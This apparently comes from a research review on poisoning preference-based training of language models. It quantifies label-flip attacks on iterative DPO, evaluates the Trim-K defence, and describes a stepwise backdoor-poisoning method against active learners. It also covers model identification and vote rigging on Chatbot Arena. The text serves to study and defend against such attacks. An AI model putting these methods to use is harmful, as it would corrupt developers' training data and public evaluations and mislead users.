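In log-linear DPO, flipping a pair's preference label shifts that pair's gradient by $\beta v$ regardless of the current weights, where $v$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves a similar result for linear reward models. For other kinds of policy, including neural networks, the shift still has an exact formula, but it depends on the current weights.

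Suppose a batch has 1,000 pairs, $\beta$ is 0.1 and an attacker flips ten labels whose feature differences all point the same way. DPO averages the loss over the batch, so the gradient shifts by

$$\frac{10 \times \beta \times |v|}{1{,}000},$$

which is 0.001 when $|v| = 1$. If the responses have grown alike and $|v| = 0.2$, the shift is 0.0002, and the attacker would need 50 flips to produce the original push. The effect on the model's choice between two such responses is 25 times smaller, because the change in the weights is a fifth as large and it acts on features that differ by a fifth as much.

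*AIPO* (2024) reports that pairs sampled from the same model resemble each other, and that iterative DPO on such pairs makes answers longer and less informative. An attacker who wanted longer answers, as in Kusaka and colleagues' experiment, would be strengthening a tendency that iterative DPO already has.

When the two responses in a pair are similar, an honest label has a weaker effect on training, just as a corrupted one does. If each round resets the reference model to the current one, every honest label starts with a gradient of $-\beta v/2$, where $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features. When all 1,000 pairs differ in the same feature and the honest labels agree, flipping ten labels reduces the total gradient by 2%, whether $|v|$ is 1 or 0.2. When only 15 pairs differ in that feature, flipping ten of their labels reverses the gradient.

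The smaller $|v|$ therefore protects a model only if training stops early. A model trained until the loss stops falling would learn the recorded majority in either case, since larger weights could make up for smaller feature differences.

### Early capture and later repair

A simple model shows how a false label in one round can affect the pairs in the next. Suppose the attacker wants answers to recommend a certain product. At first 10% of answers do, and honest labellers prefer an answer without the recommendation to one with it 73% of the time. Each round has 100,000 pairs, both answers in a pair come from the current language model, and a single weight controls how often the recommendation appears.

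If a share $q$ of answers contains the recommendation, a share $2q(1-q)$ of pairs has it in one response and not in the other. Only these pairs provide any evidence about it. In round one there are 18,000 of them. If DPO trains until the loss reaches its minimum, then

$$\text{change in } \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{w}{1-w},$$

where $w$ is the recorded win rate of the recommendation on those 18,000 pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value *TPO* uses, small majorities have large effects.

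| Flips in round one | Recorded win rate | Answers with the recommendation after round one | Pairs that differ in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | About 5 in a million | About 1 |
| 7,100 | 66% | 99% | 1,980 |
| 9,700 | 81% | All but about 5 in a million | About 1 |

With no attack, honest labels remove the recommendation in one round, so an attacker who arrives in round two and can only flip labels has almost nothing to flip. Hillel and colleagues' prompts would get around this, because an instruction to flip a coin makes the missing answer appear again. A developer could also use such prompts to repair a model, by making it produce both kinds of answer so that honest labellers can choose between them.

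With 7,100 flips, the attack succeeds but does not last. In round two, 1,980 pairs still have responses that differ on the recommendation, and honest labels on these pairs are enough to bring its share below 1% if training again runs to the minimum. Real training stops earlier, and with fewer differing pairs it changes the model less. If each round trains only long enough to cover 95% of the distance to the minimum in round one, a clean second round lowers the share from 99% to only about 86%. A clean third round removes the recommendation.

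With 9,700 flips, nearly every pair in round two has the recommendation in both responses. The honest labels then reflect other differences between the responses, so the recommendation stays. This corresponds to RUCB comparing the target with itself.

The reduction in flips compared with a fixed attacker is modest. If the developer had collected three rounds of pairs from the starting model as one dataset, reaching 99% would take about 21,000 flips. In the live loop, the attacker needs 7,100 flips in round one and about 460 in each later round to stop honest labels from winning, or about 8,000 over three rounds. The fixed attacker therefore needs a little under three times as many flips over three rounds and about four times as many over five, compared with 16 times as many in the earlier example of an attack on RUCB.

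An attacker could get most of this saving without watching the model, by falsifying the right answers in round one, because the loop then stops producing the pairs that would correct the mistake. Watching would help the attacker find the 1,980 pairs that matter in round two and decide whether to use more flips to hold the model in place.

The calculation leaves out links between the recommendation and other behaviour. In a neural network, the same weights affect many behaviours, so honest labels about tone or accuracy could weaken or strengthen the recommendation even when both responses contain it. Clean DPO removed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor although the clean data presumably never contained the trigger phrase, which suggests that indirect repair can be strong.

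Later rounds may be less able to repair the model. In a three-round experiment in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), iterative DPO raised a model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 33.4 to 40.0, then to 42.2 and 42.4. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, the first round added 8.6 points and the second 6.2, a smaller drop in gains. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of how far the weights moved.

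Repair also depends on who supplies the later labels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes "self-rewarding" models, which generate and then judge several answers to a prompt. If false labels trained such a model to prefer product recommendations, it might also favor them when judging, and later rounds would reinforce the attack without any further label flips. In a related method, the model also judges its own judgments. That might catch bad judgments, but the same model is checking itself and may repeat the bias.

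### Bandit assumptions that fail

The logarithmic attack costs for dueling bandits rest on features that iterative DPO lacks.

RUCB's exploration bonus makes it occasionally retry options it had dropped. Ordinary iterative DPO has no such bonus and compares only what the model generates, so a behaviour that becomes rare may never be tested again. This can make a successful attack last, but it can also eliminate the attacker's target behaviour before the attack begins.

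The bandit theorems also assume few options. Someone attacking a language model would have to target a class of responses, as in the product recommendation example, and no theorem covers how a neural network generalises from one response in the class to another.

The most important difference between a bandit learner and iterative DPO is how often they update. A bandit learner can change its choice after every label, but developers run iterative DPO in large batches. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) used about 160,000 prompts per round from a dataset of 790,000 mathematics prompts, which allows about five rounds. All the pairs in a round come from the same model, so the attacker must outweigh every honest label on the target behaviour in that round. In the worked example, the attacker must contend with 18,000 pairs before the model changes, whereas the RUCB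 learner in the earlier example needed at most 439 comparisons to drop a rival.

Smaller batches would bring the two settings closer. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that iterative DPO with a batch of one is essentially online DPO, apart from the choice of reference model. In online AI feedback, a language model labels pairs as the model being trained produces them. An attacker who controlled that labeller could respond to each update, and would gain more from watching the model than an attacker with only three to five chances to respond.

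### Trim-K in a live loop

Yang and colleagues (October 2026) use the gradient shift to defend DPO against flipped labels. A flip changes only the sign of $v$, so a developer can compute the size of its possible effect, $s = \beta|v|$, without knowing whether the label is correct. Trim-K takes an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest $s$ and runs DPO on the rest. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

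Trimming helps when a few pairs have much higher scores than the others. Suppose ten pairs in a batch of 1,000 have $|v| = 1$ and the rest have $|v| = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no defence, ten flips can shift the gradient by 0.001. After Trim-K removes the ten high-scoring pairs, ten flips can shift it by only about 0.0002. If every pair has $|v| = 0.2$, as might happen once a model's responses become similar, trimming barely reduces the shift.

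Yang and colleagues bound the distance between the defended gradient and the gradient of DPO on clean data. The distance comes from the flips that survive trimming and from the honest information that trimming removes. Their closed-form limit is

$$\frac{K\,\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. Without any defence, $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which already appears in the formula. The closed-form limit is therefore never better than the limit for ordinary DPO. A tighter version uses the actual bias from trimming and can show an improvement, for example when the removed pairs have the same average gradient as the rest. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem does not rank the methods.

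The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with fixed text features. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical, to measure how much the trained policy differed from one trained on clean data.

| Attack | Comparison method | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
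|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the highest scores | 0.155 (ordinary DPO) | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Aims for a chosen target policy | 0.1296 (DPO with a penalty on weight changes) | 0.1176 (with the same penalty) | 0.1232 (with the same penalty) |

Trim-K does best against the first attack because the attacker flips the kind of pair that the defence deletes. It reduced the divergence by only 9% against the targeted attack. Yang and colleagues also tested smaller budgets and report that below 20% the defence can do more harm than the attack. Most of the successful attacks on language models in the first table fall in this range, with budgets of 5% or less.

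A developer could apply Trim-K to each round of iterative DPO, since its scores depend only on the pairs and their features. A neural network's features change during training, so the developer would have to recompute them. Yang and colleagues have run only preliminary tests on small policies that are not log-linear.

The guarantee covers one fixed dataset. It compares defended training with clean training on the same pairs, but after an attack in round one, the pairs in round two differ from the ones a clean model would have produced. Limiting the error in each round doesn't limit this difference. Choosing $K$ is also harder, because an attacker with 3,000 flips could use them all in any one round. To protect all three rounds, the developer would have to remove 3,000 pairs in each, or 9,000 in total.

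Trimming can reduce the number of flips a targeted attack needs. In the product example, suppose the pairs that differ in the recommendation also have the highest scores, and the developer sets $K$ to 7,100. Trim-K then removes 7,100 of the 18,000 pairs that provide evidence about the recommendation. An attacker who knows the features can work out which pairs will remain, and needs to flip about 4,300 of the other 10,900 to reach the same recorded win rate of 66%.

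The same problem would make it harder to repair a model after a successful attack. The few pairs in which one response lacks the recommendation may stand out as the most different, so Trim-K would delete the honest labels that could correct the model. In a live loop, a developer would do better to keep those pairs and have a second, trusted labeller check their labels.

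## Active choice of comparisons and the effect of a false label

Trim-K deletes the pairs whose labels could move the model furthest. A learner that uses active querying requests labels for such pairs, because correct labels for them are the most informative. Active querying can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues' system, which combined active selection with other changes, matched the performance of 200,000 ordinary labels with fewer than 20,000. An attacker who can flip 1,000 labels would corrupt more than 5% of the smaller set, compared with 0.5% of the larger one.

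### How a learner scores candidate pairs

Under the simplest rules, the learner predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the first response wins and requests labels for the most uncertain pairs, those with $\hat p$ near one half, where the entropy $-\hat p\ln\hat p-(1-\hat p)\ln(1-\hat p)$ is highest. *CoAct* (2026) describes a two-stage version for iterative training with DPO. The learner first keeps the prompts on which the language model's own output is most uncertain, then generates pairs of responses to them and sends labellers the pairs with the least certain winner. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also selects pairs with $\hat p$ near one half and proves a bound on the number of labels needed.

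A prediction near one half can mean that the learner has too little data or that people are evenly split. Disagreement-based rules separate these cases by comparing several reward models. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one model gives the first response a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the score is $0.693-0.325=0.368$. If both give it 50%, the score is zero, because a label would not help to choose between the models.

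Rules based on expected information measure how much a label would narrow the range of plausible reward functions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights $\theta$, and let $v$ be the first response's features minus the second's. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take the features from the last layer of a neural reward model and use the Fisher information matrix

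$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,v_iv_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first response in pair $i$ wins. The inverse of $H$ approximates the spread of errors in the estimated weights. A pair adds a lot of information if its responses differ strongly and its outcome is hard to predict. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.018 when the reward gap is 4.

D-optimal selection chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of $H$. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by $1+p(1-p)\,v^\top H^{-1}v$, so the best next pair has the highest $p(1-p)\,v^\top H^{-1}v$.

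### Label savings on language models

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. It obtained labels for between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs and retrained the reward model. D-optimal selection produced the most accurate and stable reward models. It worked better with smaller batches, which would also give an attacker more chances to react.

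Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran a larger comparison. Thirty open models wrote candidate responses, and a set of small networks estimated each response's reward. The average of their estimates, plus or minus a multiple of their spread, gave an upper bound $\overline r$ and a lower bound $\underline r$. The highest and lowest plausible chances that A beats B are then

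$$\overline p=\sigma\big(\overline r(A)-\underline r(B)\big),\qquad \underline p=\sigma\big(\underline r(A)-\overline r(B)\big).$$

A language-model judge labelled one pair per prompt, and the networks were retrained after each batch. The table shows how much the resulting datasets improved a separate reward model and the average score of a DPO-fine-tuned model on four benchmarks.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Gain for the fine-tuned model | Gain for the reward model |
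|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Largest $\overline p-\underline p$ | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest $\overline p$ | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | Best and worst responses in random draws from the reward estimates | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, the pure uncertainty rule, was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and no better for the reward model. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB and DRTS, which look for pairs with a large gap in quality, outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset.

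The two kinds of rule can choose different pairs. Suppose responses A and B have estimated rewards of 2 and 0, each accurate to within 0.2, while C and D both have an estimated reward of 1, accurate to within 1. InfoMax selects C and D because C's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. DeltaUCB selects A and B because A's chance of beating B could be as high as 92%.

Evidence on active selection in online DPO is mixed. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports better results than other selection methods for a fixed number of labels, on models from three families. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a two-stage rule with random selection at equal budgets and concludes that random selection is hard to beat. In online DPO, the model being trained writes both responses, so the candidates may be too similar for selection to help much.

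### How far one flip moves the estimate

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model means finding weights that satisfy

$$\sum_i\big(o_i-\sigma(\theta\cdot v_i)\big)v_i=0,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the record shows a win for the first response and 0 otherwise. Flipping one label changes the sum by $v$ or $-v$, the same kind of fixed shift as in log-linear DPO. Since $H$ measures how fast the sum changes with the weights, the estimate has to move by about $H^{-1}v$ to bring the sum back to zero. The estimated reward gap between the two responses therefore moves by about

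$$v^\top H^{-1}v.$$

D-optimal selection chooses comparisons for which this same quantity, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, is high, so a false label on an informative comparison can mislead the learner a lot.

For example, suppose the learner has information of 100 about one feature and 4 about another. If two responses differ by 1 in the first feature only, flipping one label moves their estimated gap by $1/100=0.01$. If they differ by 1 in the second only, it moves the gap by $1/4=0.25$. Each comparison of evenly matched responses that differ by 1 in a feature adds 0.25 to the information about it, so these figures correspond to 400 and 16 labels. Counting the 16 labels directly gives the same result, since one flip changes a split of 8 to 8 into 9 to 7 and moves the estimated gap from 0 to $\ln(9/7)\approx0.25$.

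The 416 labels in this example could come from random sampling in which the second feature rarely differs between responses. Flipping a random label changes the gap for its own pair by 0.019 on average, while an attacker who waits for pairs that differ in the rare feature changes it by 0.25 per flip, 13 times as much. An active learner could reach the same precision on the rare feature with 32 labels, 16 for each feature. Every flip would then change the gap by 0.25, so an attacker who flipped labels at random would do as much damage per flip as one who waited.

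The extra damage comes from the smaller number of labels. For any dataset of $N$ labels and $d$ features,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,v_i^\top H^{-1}v_i=d,$$

so if all the contests are even, the average effect of a flip is $4d/N$, however the learner chose the pairs. If the active learner used all 416 labels and split them equally, each flip would have an effect of 0.019, including on the rare feature. Active selection with an unchanged label budget would thus make the best-placed flip far weaker. The risk arises when a developer uses selection to buy fewer labels.

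A smaller dataset helps an attacker who intercepts labels and can flip a fixed number of them, but not one whose fake accounts supply a fixed 5% of the labels. In the example, the fake accounts would supply 5% of the 16 labels on the rare feature in either design.

Rules that favour pairs with a large quality gap have a different weakness, because a false label cancels more honest ones when the reward gap is wide, about 7.4 for a gap of 2. DeltaUCB and DRTS achieved the largest savings in fine-tuning by choosing such pairs. However, a false label is easier to notice on these pairs, because most honest labellers would disagree with it.

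### When honest labels undo the damage

An active learner keeps requesting comparisons where its estimates are uncertain, so it may correct its own errors. If it increased the number of labels on the rare feature from 16 to 400, and all the new labels were honest, the effect of the flipped label would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. To keep the estimated gap off by 0.25, an attacker would need to have flipped 25 of the 400 labels. The attacker must therefore keep flipping the same share of labels, one in 16, for as long as the learner keeps requesting them.

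This correction depends on the learner querying the comparison again, and a false label does not prompt it to do so. Under D-optimal selection, a flipped label adds about as much information to $H$ as an unflipped one. The learner's uncertainty about the comparison therefore falls by about the same amount, and it goes on to query whichever comparison it is most uncertain about.

An attacker can mislead a learner that seeks out near-ties. Suppose A has beaten B in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the attacker flips six of A's wins. The record becomes 4 to 12, and the learner's estimate of A's chance of beating B falls from 62.5% to 25%. Because 25% is further from a tie, the learner favors other pairs and may not collect the answers that would expose the error.

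The correction also fails if collection ends soon after the flip, or if the model stops generating the behaviour in question, as in the earlier example of product recommendations. A learner that stops early to save labels is the most vulnerable, because it collects the fewest later answers to dilute a false one.

### Poisoned inputs that attract the selection rule

The experiments of Shen and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues do not show how often these failures occur. Shen and colleagues used a reward model to supply the labels, Melikidze and colleagues used a language-model judge, and the main tests in both studies assumed an honest labeller. Direct evidence of attacks on selection comes from experiments on image classifiers.

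Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, attack a classifier that is adapting to unfamiliar images. In each of ten rounds, the learner requests labels for the 1% of images in a pool that it is least certain about. The attacker can read the model's weights and alter a few images before they enter the pool, but cannot change any labels. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor that makes the trained model assign any image with a faint hidden pattern to a class the attacker has chosen.

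The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker ranks the new images by the model's uncertainty and keeps the most uncertain ones that truly belong to the chosen class.
2. A search program makes many slightly altered copies of each image, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness.
3. It adds the hidden pattern to every copy and keeps the one that leaves the model most uncertain.
4. It removes the pattern from that copy and repeats the search from there, for up to 15 rounds.
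5. The attacker puts the final images, with the pattern, into the pool. The learner selects them, and an honest annotator labels them correctly.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned and a wave-like pattern as the trigger. Among test images with the pattern, success is the share that the model put in the attacker's class.

| How the learner selects images | Poisoned images selected | Attack success |
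|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest margin between the top two classes | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence in the top class | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The selection rule chose 89.4% of the poisoned images, although the learner labelled only a tenth of the pool. Poisoned images therefore made up about 4.5% of the labelled data, compared with roughly 0.5% under random selection. The best result across all the tests, which used poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, was 94%.

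Choosing images near the model's decision boundary accounted for part of the gain. When the attacker skipped the search and only added the pattern to uncertain images, success was 29.7% under the entropy rule and 14.6% under random selection. But selection alone was not enough. In a test with 1% poisoning and a small patch as the trigger, success stayed around 10% even when the learner received every poisoned image in the first round.

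The attack required access to the learner's model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images on a different model, the attack did no better than under random selection, because images that confuse one network often do not confuse another. Knowing the current weights helps most just before the first round. If the learner passed over a poisoned image at the start, it rarely selected that image later, probably because the model had already changed.

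Attackers have long exploited learning systems by controlling the inputs but not the labels. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an attack on spam filters that keep learning from new mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words from a blacklisted address. The filter labels everything from that address as spam, so it learns to associate those words with spam.

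In preference learning, a system that draws its prompts from users would have the equivalent weakness. Someone who knew the reward model could write prompts whose responses were hard for the model to rank, making the system more likely to select them for labeling. If the same person also supplied the labels, the two attacks would combine. Hillel and colleagues' attacker already wrote prompts and voted on the answers, but did not have to get past a selection rule.

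### Learners that never rule anything out

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, prove that active learners can fail permanently in cases where ordinary learners recover. They study RobustCAL, which processes examples one at a time and keeps a set of candidate classifiers. It requests a label only if the candidates disagree about the example, and it periodically discards candidates with too many errors.

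If an attacker falsifies enough early labels, RobustCAL discards the best classifier. If the remaining classifiers agree on the examples that would reveal the mistake, the learner never requests labels for those examples. A learner that requests a label for every example eventually finds an accurate classifier, as long as the share of false labels approaches zero.

Relaxing the rule for discarding classifiers fixes the problem if, at each check, the total corruption up to that point is at most an eighth of the number of examples seen. Chen and colleagues propose CALruption to handle corruption concentrated at the start. It keeps every classifier, estimates how far each one trails the best, and uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting each example's label. Examples that could separate good classifiers get a high probability, but the method can still request labels for the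 others. CALruption extends the approach of *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* to active learning.

With $n$ unlabelled examples and total corruption $C$, the final error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most $\varepsilon+24C/n$. The corruption adds on the order of $C$ label requests, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's constants require at least 74 million unlabelled examples.

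The theorem covers an attacker who fixes the corruption before the run, and $C$ includes corruption of examples the learner never queries. Chen and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker who reacts to the learner.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) covers an attacker who can predict every query. The attacker may corrupt a share $\eta$ of a pool of $m$ examples and can make the learner's first $\eta m$ queries all return false labels. With 100,000 examples and 1% corrupted, the learner's first 1,000 labels might all be false.

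Their learner keeps every classifier that contradicts at most $\eta m$ of the answers so far, asks for a label whenever these classifiers disagree, and guarantees its predictions only where they all agree. It requests on the order of $\theta(\eta m+d)$ labels, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of classifiers and $\theta$ measures how widely nearly correct classifiers disagree. With $\theta=10$ and 1% corruption, the term $\theta\eta m$ is 10,000 labels, a tenth of the pool. At 10% corruption, this term equals the whole pool, so active learning saves no labels.

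The guarantee assumes that one classifier agrees with every honest label. Preference labels break this assumption because honest people disagree about close comparisons. The assumption may still be a reasonable approximation for lopsided pairs, where nearly all honest people give the same answer.

### Randomised queries and repeat labels

A learner can make its queries harder to predict by choosing some of them at random. Balcan and colleagues prove a version of their result for an attacker who must corrupt the pool without knowing the learner's random draws. The learner samples uniformly from the pool before deciding which examples to label, so if 1% of the pool is corrupt, about 1% of the sample is too. The number of labels needed no longer grows with the size of the pool, but this is an advantage over the predictable learner only when the pool is larger than the guarantee requires.

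Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising the selection rule or combining several rules, but they did not test either defence. The amount of randomness would matter. In their setting, a learner that chose half its images at random would still use the entropy rule to choose 5% of the pool. That is ten times the number of poisoned images, so all of them could still be selected. Choosing at random from the most uncertain half of the pool would be a stronger defence, because each poisoned image would have at most a 20% chance of selection. Poisoned images would make up about 1% of the labelled data instead of 4.5%, but the learner would have to label many less informative images.

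Randomised selection does little against a post-action attacker, who sees the query before falsifying the answer. An active system has already picked the pairs that matter, so a hostile labeller doesn't need to work out which they are.

Repeat labelling gives the least protection against an interceptor on the near-ties that uncertainty rules select, and more on the lopsided pairs that DeltaUCB and DRTS select. Suppose three people judge each pair, the system records the majority answer, and an interceptor wants to reverse it by flipping individual answers. If honest labellers prefer A 95% of the time, they usually all agree, and reversing a majority for A takes 1.9 flips on average. If they prefer A 60% of the time, the vote is often 2 to 1, and reversing it takes only 1.3 flips on average.

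Taking the majority of three answers does not raise the share of hostile labellers needed to reverse a preference. If hostile votes leave A with less than half of the individual answers, A also wins less than half of the three-way votes. Keeping all three answers as separate data does not reduce the average effect of a flip either if the total number of labels stays the same, because $4d/N$ depends only on that total. Repeated questions can still expose accounts that often disagree with everyone else.

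A cheaper option is to have a trusted labeller check the most influential answers. For even contests, the sum over all labels implies that fewer than $20d$ of them can move their own pair's estimated gap by more than 0.2. With 100 features, the labeller would check fewer than 2,000 labels, or under 10% of a dataset of 20,000. But if active selection let the developer stop at 2,000 labels, the limit would not rule out any of them, and the labeller might have to check them all. Weighting uncertain comparisons less, as RCDB does, would avoid the checks but discard much of the information the developer had paid for.

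## What outsiders can see and change in live feedback systems

The attack theorems for dueling bandits and online RLHF assume an attacker who sees every comparison before it reaches the learner. Few people can do this in a working system. Feedback usually comes from the public, paid annotators, or customers whose everyday use of a product counts as a rating, and each of them sees only part of the process.

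The best-documented live system is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a score for each model. Because the site ranks finished models rather than training them, studies of it show what a voter can see and change, but not how a false vote would affect later training.

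### Who sees what

The entries below for Chatbot Arena voters and product users are based on studies of the site and on companies' own descriptions. The entries for annotators and insiders are inferences from what the work requires and will vary between companies.

| | Arena voter | Product user | Paid annotator | Pipeline insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses being judged | Own pairs only | Usually one response at a time | Assigned pairs only | Possibly every pair |
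| Which model wrote them | Hidden until after the vote, but often guessable | Product known, exact version often not | Usually hidden | Usually in the records |
| Other people's labels | Public scores and some released datasets | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Rule for choosing comparisons | Partly known: mostly random, with new models appearing more often | No | No | Yes, with access to the sampling code |
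| Update schedule | Visible on the leaderboard | Sometimes announced | Rarely | Usually |
| Choice of prompt | Free | Free | Depends on the task | Can add or edit records |
| What the person can falsify | Own votes, including by abstaining | Own ratings and behaviour | Own labels | Any stored label |

An Arena voter is a small-scale post-action attacker, because they see both responses and know which one they prefer before deciding what to record. But Lyu and colleagues' attacker controls nearly every comparison that involves the target, while a voter controls only their own votes. The site adds those votes to everyone else's, so they are closer to injected fake data than to flipped labels.

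### Identifying the models

Chatbot Arena hides models' names so that voters cannot favour one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this protection on 22 models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Asking a model for its identity revealed at least its family more than 90% of the time, but the site discards votes when a response names its model. The researchers therefore trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's responses to the same prompts. When the prompts were well chosen, the classifiers recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy.

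Those tests used equal numbers of responses from the target and from other models, but the target is rare on the site. Suppose there are 129 equally common models and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the pairs that don't include the target. In 10,000 pairs, about 155 include the target and the classifier finds 147 of them, but it also wrongly flags about 490 others. Roughly three quarters of the attacker's votes would then go to the wrong model. Huang and colleagues assumed 5% error rates in their simulations, but most of their vote counts are only about 1.5% of the pairs requested, so the counts seem to leave out these mistaken votes.

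Telling many models apart is harder than recognising one. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier that distinguished 25 models with 79% accuracy. On responses from three models on the real site, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision by calculating how likely each candidate was to have written the response. For models available only through a paid interface, they compared the response with a sample from each candidate and were right a little over 40% to 50% of the time.

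### How many votes move a ranking

Huang and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million past votes and added votes from an attacker who voted only when the target seemed to be in the pair. The table lists the number of votes the attacker cast separately from the number of pairs the attacker had to request to cast them.

| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Pairs requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
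| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker spends most of the effort waiting for the target model to appear, because any given model is in fewer than 2% of pairs. Min and colleagues reduce the wait by also voting on other pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores, so a vote for a third model over the target's nearest rival also helps the target. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, voting only on the target's pairs raised it by about 4 places on average, while using every pair raised it by about 10. Min and colleagues claim gains from "only *hundreds of*" votes in their abstract, but they use 20,000 in the main experiments.

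An attacker doesn't need to know when other people vote. Adding as many as 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain in these simulations by at most one place. The gain fell more, from 9 or 10 places to between 4 and 6, when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the pairs.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Moving a model by two or three places took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. With up to 10,000 rigged votes, or 10% of the dataset, some models rose by as many as 20 places. In all three studies, the easier moves required requesting about 1% to 2% as many pairs as there were votes on record.

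Researchers found that the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, moving a model two or three places on a leaderboard with 5 million votes could take up to 100,000 rigged votes. Unlike RUCB, Chatbot Arena keeps collecting honest votes on losing models, so rigging it takes an effort more like that of corrupting a fixed dataset.

An attacker needs the fewest votes to shift a model's score when the model is new. Arena, as the site's operator now calls itself, said in its reply to critics of its testing policy that it used to list models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes. If a model has won half of its 2,000 votes and an attacker adds 100 wins, its score rises by about 17 points on the site's scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The same 100 wins would add only 0.7 points for a model with 50,000 votes.

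Rankings are also easier to change than a trained model's behaviour. Two models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a small change that would hardly affect which responses people prefer. In bandit terms, the attacker has raised regret slightly without making the learner adopt a distant target.

### Choosing the prompt

Voters on Chatbot Arena choose the prompt but not the models. They still have some influence over the responses they compare, because a prompt can make the models easier to tell apart or bring out a particular difference between them. In the LLM Hypnosis experiments, the attacker used the prompt to elicit the false answer.

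Voters can also change a ranking while voting honestly, by choosing which prompts to ask. Fleisig and colleagues call this *strategic prompting*. For example, a group of voters can ask questions in a language in which a model does unusually well. In the paper's simulations, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place through prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd through prompts in Croatian. Adding as few as 500 such prompts changed some models' ranks. The largest gain was 15 places, with up to 10,000 added votes. Choosing prompts by other features, such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity, gave gains of up to 14 places.

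The method probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues picked the language in which it ranked highest, even if that language had only 20 recorded comparisons, and then added copies of those comparisons. If a model had won a few of them by luck, the copies would preserve its inflated win rate. A real attacker would ask new questions, in Hungarian for example, and the results would reflect how good the model actually was.

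Strategic prompting weakens any defence that looks for dishonest answers, since every vote is sincere. A developer who trained on the resulting comparisons would have too much evidence from one kind of prompt, and later evaluations that reused those prompts would be skewed too. However, changing the mix of prompts cannot make a model prefer answers that honest people dislike, so an attacker with that aim still needs false labels.

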